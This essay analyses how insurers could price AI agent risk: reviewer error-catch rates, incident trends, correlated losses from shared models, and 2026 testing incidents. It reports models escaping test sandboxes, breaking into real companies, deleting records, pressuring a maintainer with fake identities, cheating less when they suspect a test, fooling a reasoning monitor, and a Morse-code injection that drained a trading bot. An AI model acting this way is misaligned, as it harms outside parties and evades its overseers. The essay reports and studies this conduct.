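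Doctors did only slightly better than the testers. The PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues in which 20 primary care doctors each edited 18 AI-drafted messages to patients, four of which contained errors. According to the medical reference service epocrates, 13 to 15 of the doctors did not adequately address the errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites another study in which clinicians who could read the source document found 50.4 percent of omissions.

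The next table puts these rates into the refund example.

| Reviewers | Share of errors caught | Errors left out of 200 | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| As assumed in the example | 80 percent | 40 | 0.42 percent |
| Clinicians with the source document | 50.4 percent | 99 | 0.66 percent |
| Doctors editing AI-drafted messages | 25–35 percent | 130–150 | 0.95–1.3 percent |
| Testers approving commands | 13.6 percent | 173 | 2.5 percent |

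At an error rate of 0.2 percent and a true harm of $1,500 per error, human review is worth its cost to society only if reviewers catch at least two thirds of errors. If they caught 13.6 percent, the company would spend $200,000 to prevent 27 errors, or about $7,400 each. Ending such review would do little harm, and the money could buy better protection elsewhere. The case for keeping people in charge therefore depends heavily on whether they actually check for errors.

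A company may not know whether its human reviewers are effective. In a preliminary study for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 12 people could describe paying less attention to AI agents but often did not notice it happening. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an improved display of an agent's actions, also with 12 people. Participants found errors faster with it, but those who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right.

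AI suggestions can also make experts less accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a medical review, describes an older experiment in which radiologists read mammograms alongside ratings that they believed came from an AI. When the rating was wrong, very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent. A reviewer whose independent answer is compared with the AI's may catch more errors than one who starts from the AI's answer, but that means paying for the work twice.

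People may review better when they have fewer and larger decisions to make. Anthropic's users reject 39 percent of the plans its agent proposes, compared with 3 percent of single actions. The two figures are not directly comparable, because users may reject a plan over taste rather than danger. Anthropic still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems, which is close to what would follow from Xu and colleagues' rule.

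### Automated checks

An insurer or a company can also pay for automated checks. Suppose an automated check of each refund cost one cent and caught 89 percent of errors, the same share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's check caught. The refund company would pay $1,000 for the checks and $13,200 for insurance, and only 22 errors would reach customers. This would cost far less than insured autonomy without checks and harm fewer customers than full human review. Adding human review of every request would cost over $11,000 for each further error prevented.

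The 89 percent probably doesn't apply to refunds, because a command that wipes a database looks dangerous, while a wrong refund decision may look ordinary. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems look for them. Each system caught between 30 and 71, and together they caught 93. Litvak did not count false alarms, which matter because someone has to check each one. Catalini and colleagues warn that AI checkers share blind spots with the AI they check, but Litvak found that the systems' errors overlapped only in part, so using several helps.

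A company can also use software to select which cases people review. If the software flagged 18,800 of the 100,000 refund requests and these contained 150 of the 200 errors, reviewing only those requests would cost $37,600. The company's total bill would fall from $120,000 to $85,600, and 80 errors would reach customers instead of 200. But if the flagged requests contained only 60 errors, their error rate would be 0.32 percent, which is below the break-even rate, and the company would stop reviewing them too.

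Reviewing cases flagged by AI works better when people also check some cases the AI did not flag. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates checks on payments in the US food benefit programme, where each state or territory has to keep errors below a target. If people corrected 60 percent of the real errors that AI flagged, 17 jurisdictions would meet the target by reviewing flagged cases alone, and 24 would if they added ordinary review. If people corrected every flagged error, those numbers would rise only to 21 and 27. Ordinary review helps because it can find types of error that the AI cannot detect.

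Missing information is one such type. All seven errors that Litvak's systems missed were passages deleted from a paper. Fox and colleagues had AI judges score medical notes with a single flaw and correct versions of the same notes. The judges gave the flawed note the lower score 79 to 94 percent of the time when something had been added or altered, but only 50 to 63 percent of the time when something was missing, where guessing would give 50. They did better when they first listed the facts the note should contain and then checked for each one, but the better of two methods for doing this still found only 36.9 percent of the notes with omissions. Doctors in the planted-error research caught omissions about as often as other errors. A patient is unlikely to notice that a note leaves out an allergy until the omission causes harm, so omissions may be among the errors least likely to lead to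 a claim. An insurer that pays only for claims would then have little reason to ask anyone to look for them.

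## AI incidents and AI usage since 2023: a falling rate and a rising total

The refund company's agent became five times as accurate, but 200 errors a year still reached customers because the company stopped reviewing the agent's decisions. Growth in use can also cancel out such an improvement. In July 2026 AIUC, which certifies and insures AI agents, estimated how far growth in use has done this across the AI industry.

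### Four times the incidents, nineteen times the use

AIUC wanted to measure AI incidents relative to use, much as road deaths are measured per mile. No dataset provides that rate, so it built an index of incidents and an index of use, and set both to 1 in 2023. Trout and colleagues reported that by 2025 the incident index had reached 3.77 and the use index 19.26.

3.77 / 19.26 = 0.196

AI incidents roughly doubled each year, while AI use grew by a factor of about 4.5 a year. Over two years, the total number of incidents nearly quadrupled, but incidents per unit of use fell by about 80 percent.

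The incident index averages four series. One counts entries about generative AI in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue based mainly on news reports. Another counts lawsuits over generative AI, 173 in three years. The other two use OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures about banned accounts, moderated content and reports of child abuse material. The usage index averages Gemini's monthly users, ChatGPT's weekly users, messages sent to ChatGPT, the tokens (chunks of text) that models process, and companies' spending on access to models. AIUC gave spending double weight because the other series mostly measure consumer use.

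It then recalculated the ratio without each series in turn. The 2025 rate ranged from 11 to 31 percent of the 2023 rate, so the fall did not depend on any single series. The rate also fell in 35 of the 36 cases that left out two series at a time. In the exception, the incident index contained only the companies' disclosures, which have almost no data for 2023.

The fourfold rise in incidents is less certain than the fall in the rate. Database entries roughly doubled and lawsuits tripled, and without OpenAI's disclosures the incident index rises only 2.54-fold. OpenAI's figures count material that it removed, possibly before anyone was hurt, and they increase when the company searches harder for such material. Recorded harm outside the companies' own reports probably rose two- or threefold.

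The size of the fall is also uncertain. In one comparison within a single company, AIUC set OpenAI's moderation figures against messages to ChatGPT. From 2024 to 2025 the moderation figures grew by a factor of 5.1 and messages by a factor of 5.8, so the rate fell by only about 12 percent. In a typical year of the full index, it fell by more than half. Better detection may hide some of the improvement at OpenAI, but some of the improvement in the full index may come from how it measures use. If a model processes ten times as many tokens to answer the same question, incidents per token fall by 90 percent even though people are no safer.

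Trout and colleagues admit most of these problems. Their three annual figures are too few to establish a statistical trend, and the incident index adds together actual harm, prevented misuse and unproven allegations. They also suspect that the database misses a growing share of incidents as AI becomes routine and less newsworthy. If it caught one incident in ten in 2023, it would have to catch only about one in fifty by 2025 for the true rate to have stayed the same. That would be a steep drop in coverage, but companies have good reasons not to publicise internal failures, and nobody knows how many there are.

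### Counts for 2026

The best-known yearly totals come from the same database, so they are only a partial check on AIUC's work. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 233 incidents involving all kinds of AI in 2024 and 362 in 2025. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), a paper that groups AI harms by the life stage of the people affected, gives 149 for 2023 and calls all three figures severe underestimates.

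The database has continued to grow. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2025) listed 101 new entries for August to October 2025. The next roundup (Atherton, 2026) listed 108, and the one for February to April 2026 listed 109. The number rose to 148 for May to July, but Atherton warns against reading this as a measure of how often harm occurred. At least 15 of the 148 entries concern Kosovo, partly because Atherton searched for cases there, and some entries from elsewhere are dated as far back as 2020.

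In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, used posts on X instead of news reports. They collected more than 183,000 records of conversations with AI systems that people had posted there, and looked for scheming, meaning that a system covertly pursues goals its users or developers do not share, and for related behaviour such as ignoring instructions. They found 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026. The monthly number rose 4.9-fold over the period, while posts discussing the subject rose only 1.7-fold, so growing interest does not explain all of the increase.

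At AIUC's average growth rate, AI use would have risen about 1.9 times in those five months. Incidents of this kind therefore grew much faster than AI use overall. Agents account for many of these incidents and are probably spreading faster than other AI, so the rate per agent task may not have risen. But there is no good reason to assume it fell by 80 percent.

The increase continued into the summer. The Loss of Control Observatory, funded by Britain's AI Security Institute, recorded over 300 incidents in July 2026, nearly twice June's figure, according to the OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). Many such incidents do no measurable damage.

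Other counts differ widely because they define an incident differently. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a curated list of agents acting clearly against their users' intentions, has 44 cases. Marcus (2026), in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, cites an Axios report of at least tens of thousands of incidents at OpenAI and other companies, most of them not known to have caused harm outside those companies. These counts are little use for estimating a total. They are consistent only in showing that recorded incidents are rising.

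### When total harm falls

Total harm is the product of three numbers:

total harm = number of tasks × errors per task × average harm per error

Total harm falls only if harm per task falls by a larger factor than the number of tasks grows. When use grows 19.26-fold, harm per task has to fall by more than about 95 percent. AIUC's 80 percent reduction is large, but far too small to lower the total.

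Price links the two sides, because people use a system more when it is cheaper. Suppose an agent costs $1.80 a task to run and gets 1 task in 500 wrong. Each error does $400 of harm, victims claim all of it, and the insurer charges 1.5 times the expected loss, or $1.20 a task. Suppose also that halving the cost of a task doubles the number of tasks. The table shows what happens when the error rate halves, first alone and then together with a fall in running costs.

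| | Running cost per task | Premium per task | Tasks a year | Errors a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $1.80 | $1.20 | 100,000 | 200 |
| Error rate halves | $1.80 | $0.60 | 125,000 | 125 |
| Error rate halves and running costs fall | $0.40 | $0.60 | 300,000 | 300 |
| The same, with a flat annual premium | $0.40 | None | 750,000 | 750 |

In the third row, use triples and total harm rises by half, from $80,000 to $120,000. The rise comes from cheaper computing, which lowers the cost of each task without making it safer. Better accuracy on its own cuts errors from 200 to 125. It lowers the cost of a task by only a fifth, and use would have to be much more sensitive to price for the extra tasks to cancel the reduction in errors.

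### Premiums per task and flat premiums

The last row shows why it matters how an insurer charges. With a flat annual premium, another task adds nothing to the insurance bill until renewal, so the company counts only its own $0.40 cost and ignores the $0.40 of expected harm. It will therefore run a task worth $0.50 to it, even though the total cost is $0.80. Shavell described this activity-level problem for careful drivers. A premium per task makes the company count the harm each time, though it overcharges slightly because of the loading.

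An insurer that collected $180,000 in flat premiums and paid $300,000 in claims would raise the price at renewal. By then the company may have rebuilt its work around the agent, and it will pay the increase, as most cyber customers did in 2021.

Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers measure AI use directly, by counting calls to a model or the tokens it processes, and get the figures from the model's provider. Their partners' data suggest that use jumps when a company moves from a pilot to full production, which a premium based on revenue would not reflect. With metered premiums, light users would no longer subsidise heavy ones, and cover would become affordable for companies that a flat price had shut out. Metering might therefore restrain the heaviest users while bringing in new ones, so it could raise or lower the total.

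The unit used to set the premium also matters, because a premium per token would charge a company more if its agent checked its own work, which uses more tokens. A premium per payment or per customer decision would follow the harm more closely, though insurers would need different units for different jobs.

### Larger single losses

AIUC's index gives every incident the same weight, so a refund dispute counts as much as a death. Trout and colleagues think the largest losses are growing. In 2022 the notable case was an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy. By 2025 Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, was suing Google, blaming false claims in Google's AI search results for the loss of contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. Plaintiffs have since filed a growing number of wrongful death suits against AI companies, and Trout and colleagues think these could each settle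 for millions or tens of millions.

Agents that control money create another kind of loss. One of Atherton's entries for May 2026 describes a user who hid instructions in Morse code and reportedly got a trading bot linked to the chatbot Grok to transfer $200,000 in cryptocurrency.

A few famous cases are weak evidence about the whole distribution of losses. The largest loss tends to grow with the number of incidents, even if the distribution stays the same. If losses of twice the size are half as common, four times as many incidents would make the largest loss about four times as large. The difference between Air Canada's $812 refund and a death is much greater than that, but the refund was a famous loss and not necessarily the largest of its year. Several of the big cases are also still allegations.

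A better reason to expect larger losses is that people are giving AI more consequential work. Trout and colleagues report that the length of the tasks coding agents can finish unaided doubles about every four months. They also cite experiments in which reliability, meaning consistent and predictable performance that holds up in unusual conditions, improved more slowly than capability. A company may give an agent a bigger job once the agent can usually do it, well before it can do it reliably. If the average loss per incident rose fivefold, it would cancel the 80 percent fall in the incident rate.

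### What insurers gain from growth

If an insurer always charges 1.5 times expected claims, its loading, the amount it charges above those claims, is proportional to them. In the first row of the table, the loading is $40,000 a year. It falls to $25,000 when the error rate halves and nothing else changes. When cheaper computing triples use and errors rise to 300, it grows to $60,000, so insurers as a group would earn the most in the case where the most people are harmed.

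A single insurer still gains by preventing losses, as Ben-Shahar and Logue argue, and lower premiums also enlarge the market. Both give insurers a reason to reduce the harm per task, but not the number of tasks. Trout and colleagues cite a survey of German businesses in which cyber losses rose about 70 percent over four years for insured companies and 250 percent across the economy. Careful companies may be more likely to buy cover, but even if insurance explains the whole difference, it slowed the growth in losses without reversing it.

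An insurer has more reason to reduce total harm when it already covers the human work that AI replaces. A car insurer that covers both human and automated driving, for example, pays for crashes of either kind. The risk of a catastrophic loss also gives insurers reason to limit AI use, because another customer adds more to the worst-case loss than to profit. Insurers have no such reason to limit use when nobody claims for the harm.

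### When a larger total is acceptable

A rising total is not necessarily bad. In the third row of the table, every task is worth at least $1.00 to the company and costs $0.80, including harm. If victims are fully compensated, the extra 200,000 tasks leave society better off, even with 100 more errors. People accept the same trade-off when they build more roads or perform more operations. The argument is weaker when victims are not compensated, and weaker still when someone dies, because money cannot make up for a death.

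AI may also replace work that people did less safely. If human clerks got 1 request in 200 wrong and an AI agent got 1 in 1,000 wrong, the agent would lower total errors as long as clerks would otherwise have done more than a fifth of its tasks. The incident databases cannot show whether this is happening, because they record AI's errors but not the human errors it prevents. A hospital or an insurer with years of claims for the same task could make the comparison, as Swiss Re did for cars.

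Neither defence covers all of the recorded harm. Of the 148 entries that Atherton listed for May to July 2026, 27 concern scams, such as cloned voices of relatives asking for money. More scams bring no added benefit to offset the losses. Scammers also do not buy liability insurance, so neither a per-task nor a flat premium makes their use of AI more expensive.

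## The 2026 agent break-ins: failures that claims records do not show

Incident databases depend on somebody noticing and reporting a failure. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, disclosed that AI models under test had broken into outsiders' computer systems or tried to. Some victims learned of the break-ins only when the developer contacted them. The tests measured how well the models could hack, which developers want to know before release, so the testers had switched off safeguards that normally block hacking.

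### Who noticed

Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, detected an intrusion by an autonomous AI system. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported that the system had reached some internal datasets and several credentials. The company did not yet know whose AI it was. On July 19 OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alarm, and two days later OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible. The models had broken out of a sealed test environment and searched for the answers to the test. They had also got into four accounts on other services.

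OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own test logs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs, out of 141,006, in which models entered the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left a connection open. In one incident, the fictional target shared its name with a real company, and the model attacked the real one. Anthropic later added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In another incident, 15 outside systems ran harmful software that a model had published, and the model then got into a security company's database.

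The earliest of these break-ins happened in April. When Anthropic tried to contact the organisations in late July, it reached two, and neither had noticed anything. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed.

Irregular, an outside company, built the tests in all four incidents. It also ran tests for other developers and says it told all those affected in late July. Meta confirmed on August 5 that one of its models had exploited a weakness in another company's service, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), which also cites a report that the model altered the company's systems. The Wall Street Journal made Google's case public on September 18. In The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026), Google says that its model entered three companies' websites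 in May, that it stopped when it recognised they were real, and that the companies now know about the break-ins. The model reportedly took no information, according to Kerns's *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (2026).

AISI discovered its incident on July 28, when its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent invented several identities and used them to press the maintainer of a public software project to accept harmful code, but the maintainer refused. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

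### Why the claims record stays clean

None of these accounts reports an insurance claim. In late August, Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), a reprinted Reuters article, said the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had caused no reported damage. That probably means only that nobody had published the costs. Hugging Face rebuilt machines, replaced credentials and hired outside investigators, and cyber policies usually cover such work. The company may have paid for it itself, or filed a claim without disclosing it.

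A victim that has not noticed a break-in cannot claim for it. A victim that has noticed may find it hard to put a dollar value on copied data, and a developer worried about its reputation may pay for the repairs directly. In all these cases, the insurer's claims records look the same as if no break-in had happened.

Insurers can also record a claim under the wrong cause. In July Anthropic judged its incidents closer to operational failures than to model failures, because the models had been working from false information. Six weeks later, after studying the incidents more closely, it concluded that the models had pursued their task recklessly and explained away strong evidence that they were on the real internet. An adjuster who closed the file in August would have recorded a configuration mistake, and the insurer would then have asked its next customer about network settings but not about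 which model the customer used.

These events may be a poor guide to the risk in ordinary use. A company that uses an agent to handle refunds does not ask it to hack anything, and it keeps the safeguards on. Anthropic thinks break-ins like these are unlikely in ordinary use, and found that safeguards in one of its released models would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth. It would be a mistake for an insurer to base the refund company's premium on the failure rate from a hacking test. But a lack of claims from ordinary use is weak evidence that the risk is small, because the losses that matter most are too rare to have appeared yet.

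### Ten thousand clean years

Suppose an insurer has collected 10,000 policy-years (one customer covered for one year is one policy-year) without a catastrophic claim. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe is p, and each policy-year is independent, the chance of a clean record over n policy-years is

(1 − p)^n

At 95 percent confidence, the insurer can rule out only values of p that would have produced a clean record less than 5 percent of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives a p of about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. The table applies it to a catastrophe that would cost $1 billion.

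| Policy-years with no catastrophe | Highest yearly chance the record allows | Expected loss per policy-year at that chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | $3 million |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | $300,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 3 in 1,000,000 | $3,000 |

The true chance could be far below these limits. If it were 1 in a million, the expected loss would be $1,000 a year, and the record of 10,000 clean policy-years would look the same. Using that record, two insurers could reasonably set prices 300 times apart. Customers will usually buy from the cheaper one, so competition tends to favor the insurer with the most optimistic guess.

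Driverless cars are the established example of this problem. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated that driverless cars would have to go 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that they were no more deadly than the American average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Waymo had reached 200 million driverless miles by February 2026, which would be too few even if nobody had died in them.

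Car insurers get around this by looking at smaller crashes, which are common and often have the same causes as fatal ones. The equivalent for an AI agent is less clear. If an agent gets very few refunds wrong, an insurer can conclude that it reads refund requests well, but can learn little about whether it would break into a supplier's system if that were the only way to finish a task.

The claims record also goes out of date faster for agents. With about eight months between releases, an insurer would need 15,000 customers on the same agent to collect 10,000 policy-years before the next version appeared. Those customers would share the agent's faults, so their claim-free years would not be independent, and the rule of three would make the record look more informative than it is.

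### Pricing from tests

Trout and colleagues propose that insurers test agents directly and use the scores to help set premiums. Cyber insurers have a precedent in the penetration test, in which a customer pays friendly hackers to attack its systems. The main advantage of testing is that an insurer does not have to wait for an agent to face a rare temptation to break the rules, because a tester can put it in that position a hundred times in an afternoon.

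Anthropic did something like this after the break-ins. It tested several of its models in a simulated hacking exercise that could not be solved within the permitted area. Claude Mythos 5, the model that had published the harmful software, took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 percent of the time. Forty runs of each model would be enough to tell those rates apart.

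To turn such scores into a premium, an insurer also needs to know how often real jobs put the agent in a position like the one in the test. Suppose a company's agent does 10,000 jobs a year, one job in 50,000 puts it in that position, and each break-in costs $500,000.

| Model's score in the test | Expected break-ins a year | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | 0.16 | $80,000 |
| 30 percent | 0.06 | $30,000 |

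Switching to the safer model would save the company $50,000 a year, before loading, which is a real reward. But only the first column comes from the test. The 1 in 50,000 figure is invented, and if the true figure were 1 in 500,000, both expected losses would be ten times smaller. Insurers can use test scores to rank customers by risk long before anyone knows what premium to charge.

The results for Mythos 5 show how much test conditions matter. In AISI's exercise, the model took unauthorised action in 9 of 43 runs, about one in five. In the logs that Anthropic searched first, which covered many models and many tests, the rate of break-ins was about 1 in 23,500. Someone who read 10,000 of those logs at random would have had a nearly two-in-three chance of missing all six runs with break-ins.

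### When the model suspects a test

A car normally behaves the same on a test track whether or not anyone is measuring it, though Volkswagen's diesel engines had software that detected emissions tests. AI models, by contrast, increasingly mention in their reasoning that they may be in a test. In AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends.

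One small experiment suggests that a model can behave differently when it knows it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs on a task that offered a chance to cheat. When the instructions began with a sentence saying that the task measured agents' behaviour, it cheated in 7 percent. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57 to 53 percent. The experiment took a couple of days and compared the models on one task, and its author calls it very tentative. But if an insurer priced a policy on the 7 percent rate and the agent misbehaved at the 34 percent rate in real use, the premium would cover about a fifth of the expected loss.

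Anthropic's own figures also suggest that awareness of a test affects a model's choices, but they don't settle the size of the effect. Using tools that read a model's internal activity, the company linked this awareness to an actual choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 32 percent for Opus 5. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company did not say whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. An insurer would need to know the direction and size of the effect to correct a test score.

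The break-ins suggest there may be no single way to correct test scores. In the cheating experiment, a hint about testing made the model behave better. In Anthropic's worst incident, Mythos 5 justified its attack by repeatedly writing that its surroundings were simulated. A model may score too well if it treats the situation as a test of its conduct, or too badly if it treats it as a game.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI researchers Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the July incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise testers to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model describes the people as simulated in its reasoning. Anthropic similarly found that clearer hints that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more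 likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

I think an insurer should therefore raise the price a lot for a bad test result and lower it only a little for a good one. This is still better than relying on claims records, which contain no bad results for these risks. But it gives a developer less to gain from a good score, and so less reason to pay for testing.

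### Monitoring, near misses and replays

One way around test awareness is to monitor agents at work. Monitoring software can block a dangerous action and record the attempt, and attempts are far more frequent than losses. If an insurer knew that a customer's software had blocked 50 serious attempts in a year, and that such software misses 1 in 100, it could estimate about one successful attempt every two years, even with no claims.

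The miss rate is the weak part of that calculation. When Anthropic ran its monitors over the logs of its incidents, new software that blocks actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. A separate monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led it, too, to treat everything as simulated. Anthropic also already knew about these incidents and could study them before choosing its monitors. AISI reported in December that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

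Another approach comes from US aviation, where pilots and air traffic controllers can confidentially report dangerous moments to a system run by NASA, whether or not anyone got hurt. Trout and colleagues want the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, to set up an anonymous version for AI. They also want the law to require disclosure of severe incidents. In August the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) published a letter calling for disclosure requirements for tests of the most advanced models.

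OpenAI's case shows what such reports might catch. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in a training run first reached the internet without permission on May 26, and one team noticed unauthorised access in late May. In early July agents overloaded an internal service and caused an outage. The security team fixed the faults it found, but the people in charge did not realise that agents had been getting online and passing messages to one another. Testing resumed, and within a week the agents were inside Hugging Face. In May no outsider had yet lost anything to the agents behind the attack, so there would have been no claim to record. Reporting the near miss outside the team could have led someone to ask harder questions six weeks earlier.

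The whole industry could learn what goes wrong from an anonymous database, but an underwriter could not use it to find out which applicants had those failures. Named reports would make that possible, but they would also give companies the same reason to write nothing down that cyber victims' lawyers already have. Trout and colleagues also suggest that insurers require a structured technical report before settling any major claim, which avoids the problem only after a loss has happened.

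Replaying real events may be the most useful of these replies, because a record holds one outcome and a replay can show how likely it was. In one of Anthropic's incidents, which looks like the mildest of the cases, an internal research model broke into a company's system, concluded that the target was real and stopped. When Anthropic restarted the model from points along the way, it carried on attacking in most of the replays, so its stopping may have been luck. An insurer that saw only the original event would have underestimated the model's risk.

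The newer models that attacked in 30 percent of runs always wrote beforehand that the setting was simulated. They were correct, since replays are simulations, so Anthropic is cautious about what the figure means for real use.

### An agent acting as designed

Reuters interviewed eight insurance executives, as well as analysts, and found that insurers including MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing the wording of their cyber policies while developers were investigating. The insurers were mostly clarifying how existing policies apply to AI and, unlike general liability insurers, were adding few exclusions. QBE said that the policy still pays if an AI failure leads to an ordinary cyber incident, and called AI "a risk amplifier, not a fundamentally new cyber risk". Beazley said that customers want their broad cyber policies to include AI risks and that it was developing new cover. MSIG's head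 of cyber for North America expected insurers to keep revising their language as AI becomes able to carry out attacks by itself.

Coverage depends largely on what counts as an attack. Most cyber policies pay after a security event, such as a criminal or a disloyal employee getting into a system without permission. Hugging Face's loss fits that description fairly well, because outsiders entered without permission. It probably makes little difference to the victim's policy that the outsiders were software and that nobody had told them to break in.

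The position is less certain when the agent belongs to the company that suffers the loss. In Reuters' example, a company gives an agent access to its network to repair security weaknesses, but the agent exploits one and exposes private data. No hacker is involved, and the company authorized the agent's access. Karthik Ramakrishnan, who runs the AI insurer Armilla, calls these the "harder cases".

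Finally, an agent may work as designed but make an expensive decision, such as selling stock at the wrong price. An executive at Verisk said that some insurers may not class this as a cyber event, and that targeted exclusions for it are under discussion. The company would then have to rely on its professional liability policy, which may have its own AI exclusion.

A rule like that could restrain autonomy, because the more an agent may do without asking, the more of its mistakes fall within its authority and the weaker the company's cyber claim becomes. A company that understood this would have a reason to limit the agent's permissions. But it could more easily write strict limits into the agent's instructions, leave its actual access unchanged, and argue after a loss that the agent had exceeded its authority. To close that gap, the insurer would have to refuse claims unless the company had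 enforced the limits with technical controls.

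## One model behind many policies: losses that arrive together

An insurer can misjudge one customer's agent and stay in business, because other customers' premiums pay for the mistake. This works only if the others don't claim in the same year. If their agents all run on the same foundation model, one fault could bring claims from all of them, and selling more policies would increase the insurer's total losses.

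### A thousand policies

Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies of $1 million each, and each customer has a 1 percent chance a year of a loss that uses up the whole policy. The insurer can expect 10 such losses a year, for a total of $10 million. If the losses are independent, even a year so bad that it happens only once in 200 years would bring only about 19. European solvency rules use the same 1-in-200 standard to set how much money insurers must hold.

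Now suppose the 1 percent chance comes from a single fault in a model that all 1,000 customers use. In 99 years out of 100 nobody claims, and in the other year everybody does. The table compares the two cases, assuming investors want a 10 percent yearly return on the capital they put up and ignoring the insurer's expenses.

| | Independent losses | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss a year | $10 million | $10 million |
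| Loss in a 1 in 200 year | About $19 million | $1 billion |
| Premium per policy | About $10,800 | $100,000 |

Few customers would pay $100,000 a year to cover a 1 percent chance of losing $1 million. The insurer could lower the price by passing some of the risk to a reinsurer that also covers hurricanes and earthquakes, since those are unlikely to strike in the same year as a software fault. Reinsurance pooling works for shared AI failures unless the loss is large compared with everything else the reinsurer covers, so CSIS goes too far when it says that such pooling does not work.

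Xu and colleagues give the general result. Let q be the yearly chance of a shared fault, S the average loss per policy in a year with the fault, and I the average loss in a year without it. As the number of policies grows, the variance of the average loss per policy approaches

q(1 − q)(S − I)²

The formula does not include the number of policies, so the standard deviation per policy is the same whether the insurer has a hundred customers or a million. In the example, where q is 0.01, S is $1 million and I is zero, it is about $99,500. If losses were independent, it would be about $3,150 per policy with 1,000 policies and $315 with 100,000.

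### Three providers

Trout and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for more than 80 percent of the foundation models that businesses deploy. Three cloud companies also supply roughly 60 percent of the computing that agents run on. These are shares of the whole market, and an insurer's own customers may be more concentrated. For example, if an insurer specializes in small law firms, most of its customers might use the same research tool. Trout and colleagues say that nobody systematically tracks which providers deployed agents depend on.

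Insuring customers who use different models makes very large losses less likely if the models fail independently. If the 1,000 policies were split equally among three providers, each with its own 1 percent chance of a fault, the expected loss would still be $10 million, but the 1 in 200 year would cost about $333 million instead of $1 billion. But if half of each provider's risk came from a weakness common to all three, there would be a 1 in 200 chance that every customer claimed, and the insurer would need $1 billion again.

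### Two shared events

In 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, to make it more agreeable, then withdrew the update a week later after many users found the model sycophantic. Trout and colleagues mention that such a model may reinforce a user's delusions. Claims for that kind of harm would reach an insurer slowly, if at all, because a person who acted on a delusion might not sue for a year and would then have to prove that the model's flattery caused the harm.

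On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reports that the order applied even to Anthropic's non-citizen staff. The company switched both models off for everyone. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Customers who used it through the large cloud companies waited a little longer.

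Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) apologises for the disruption but does not estimate what customers lost. Anthropic's other models kept working, so many customers could probably switch to one of those or to a rival's. A company that had tested its agent only on Fable had to stop using it or run it untested on another model. If the company switched, an insurer that had set the premium from Fable's test scores would have been covering a different agent for 19 days.

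OpenAI changed its model on purpose, and Anthropic's models went offline because of a government order, so neither event was a typical technical fault. A cyber policy that covers attacks and system failures would probably not cover losses from the Anthropic shutdown. The order also created work for companies that had lost nothing. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide, advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality.

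### What backups can and cannot do

Most companies that build AI applications keep a backup model from another provider ready, according to Trout and colleagues. Providers also run several families of models that fail in different ways. Both measures work well against an outage, because the company knows at once that the model has stopped. But agents often fail silently, producing plausible wrong answers, and a backup doesn't take over from a model that appears to be working normally.

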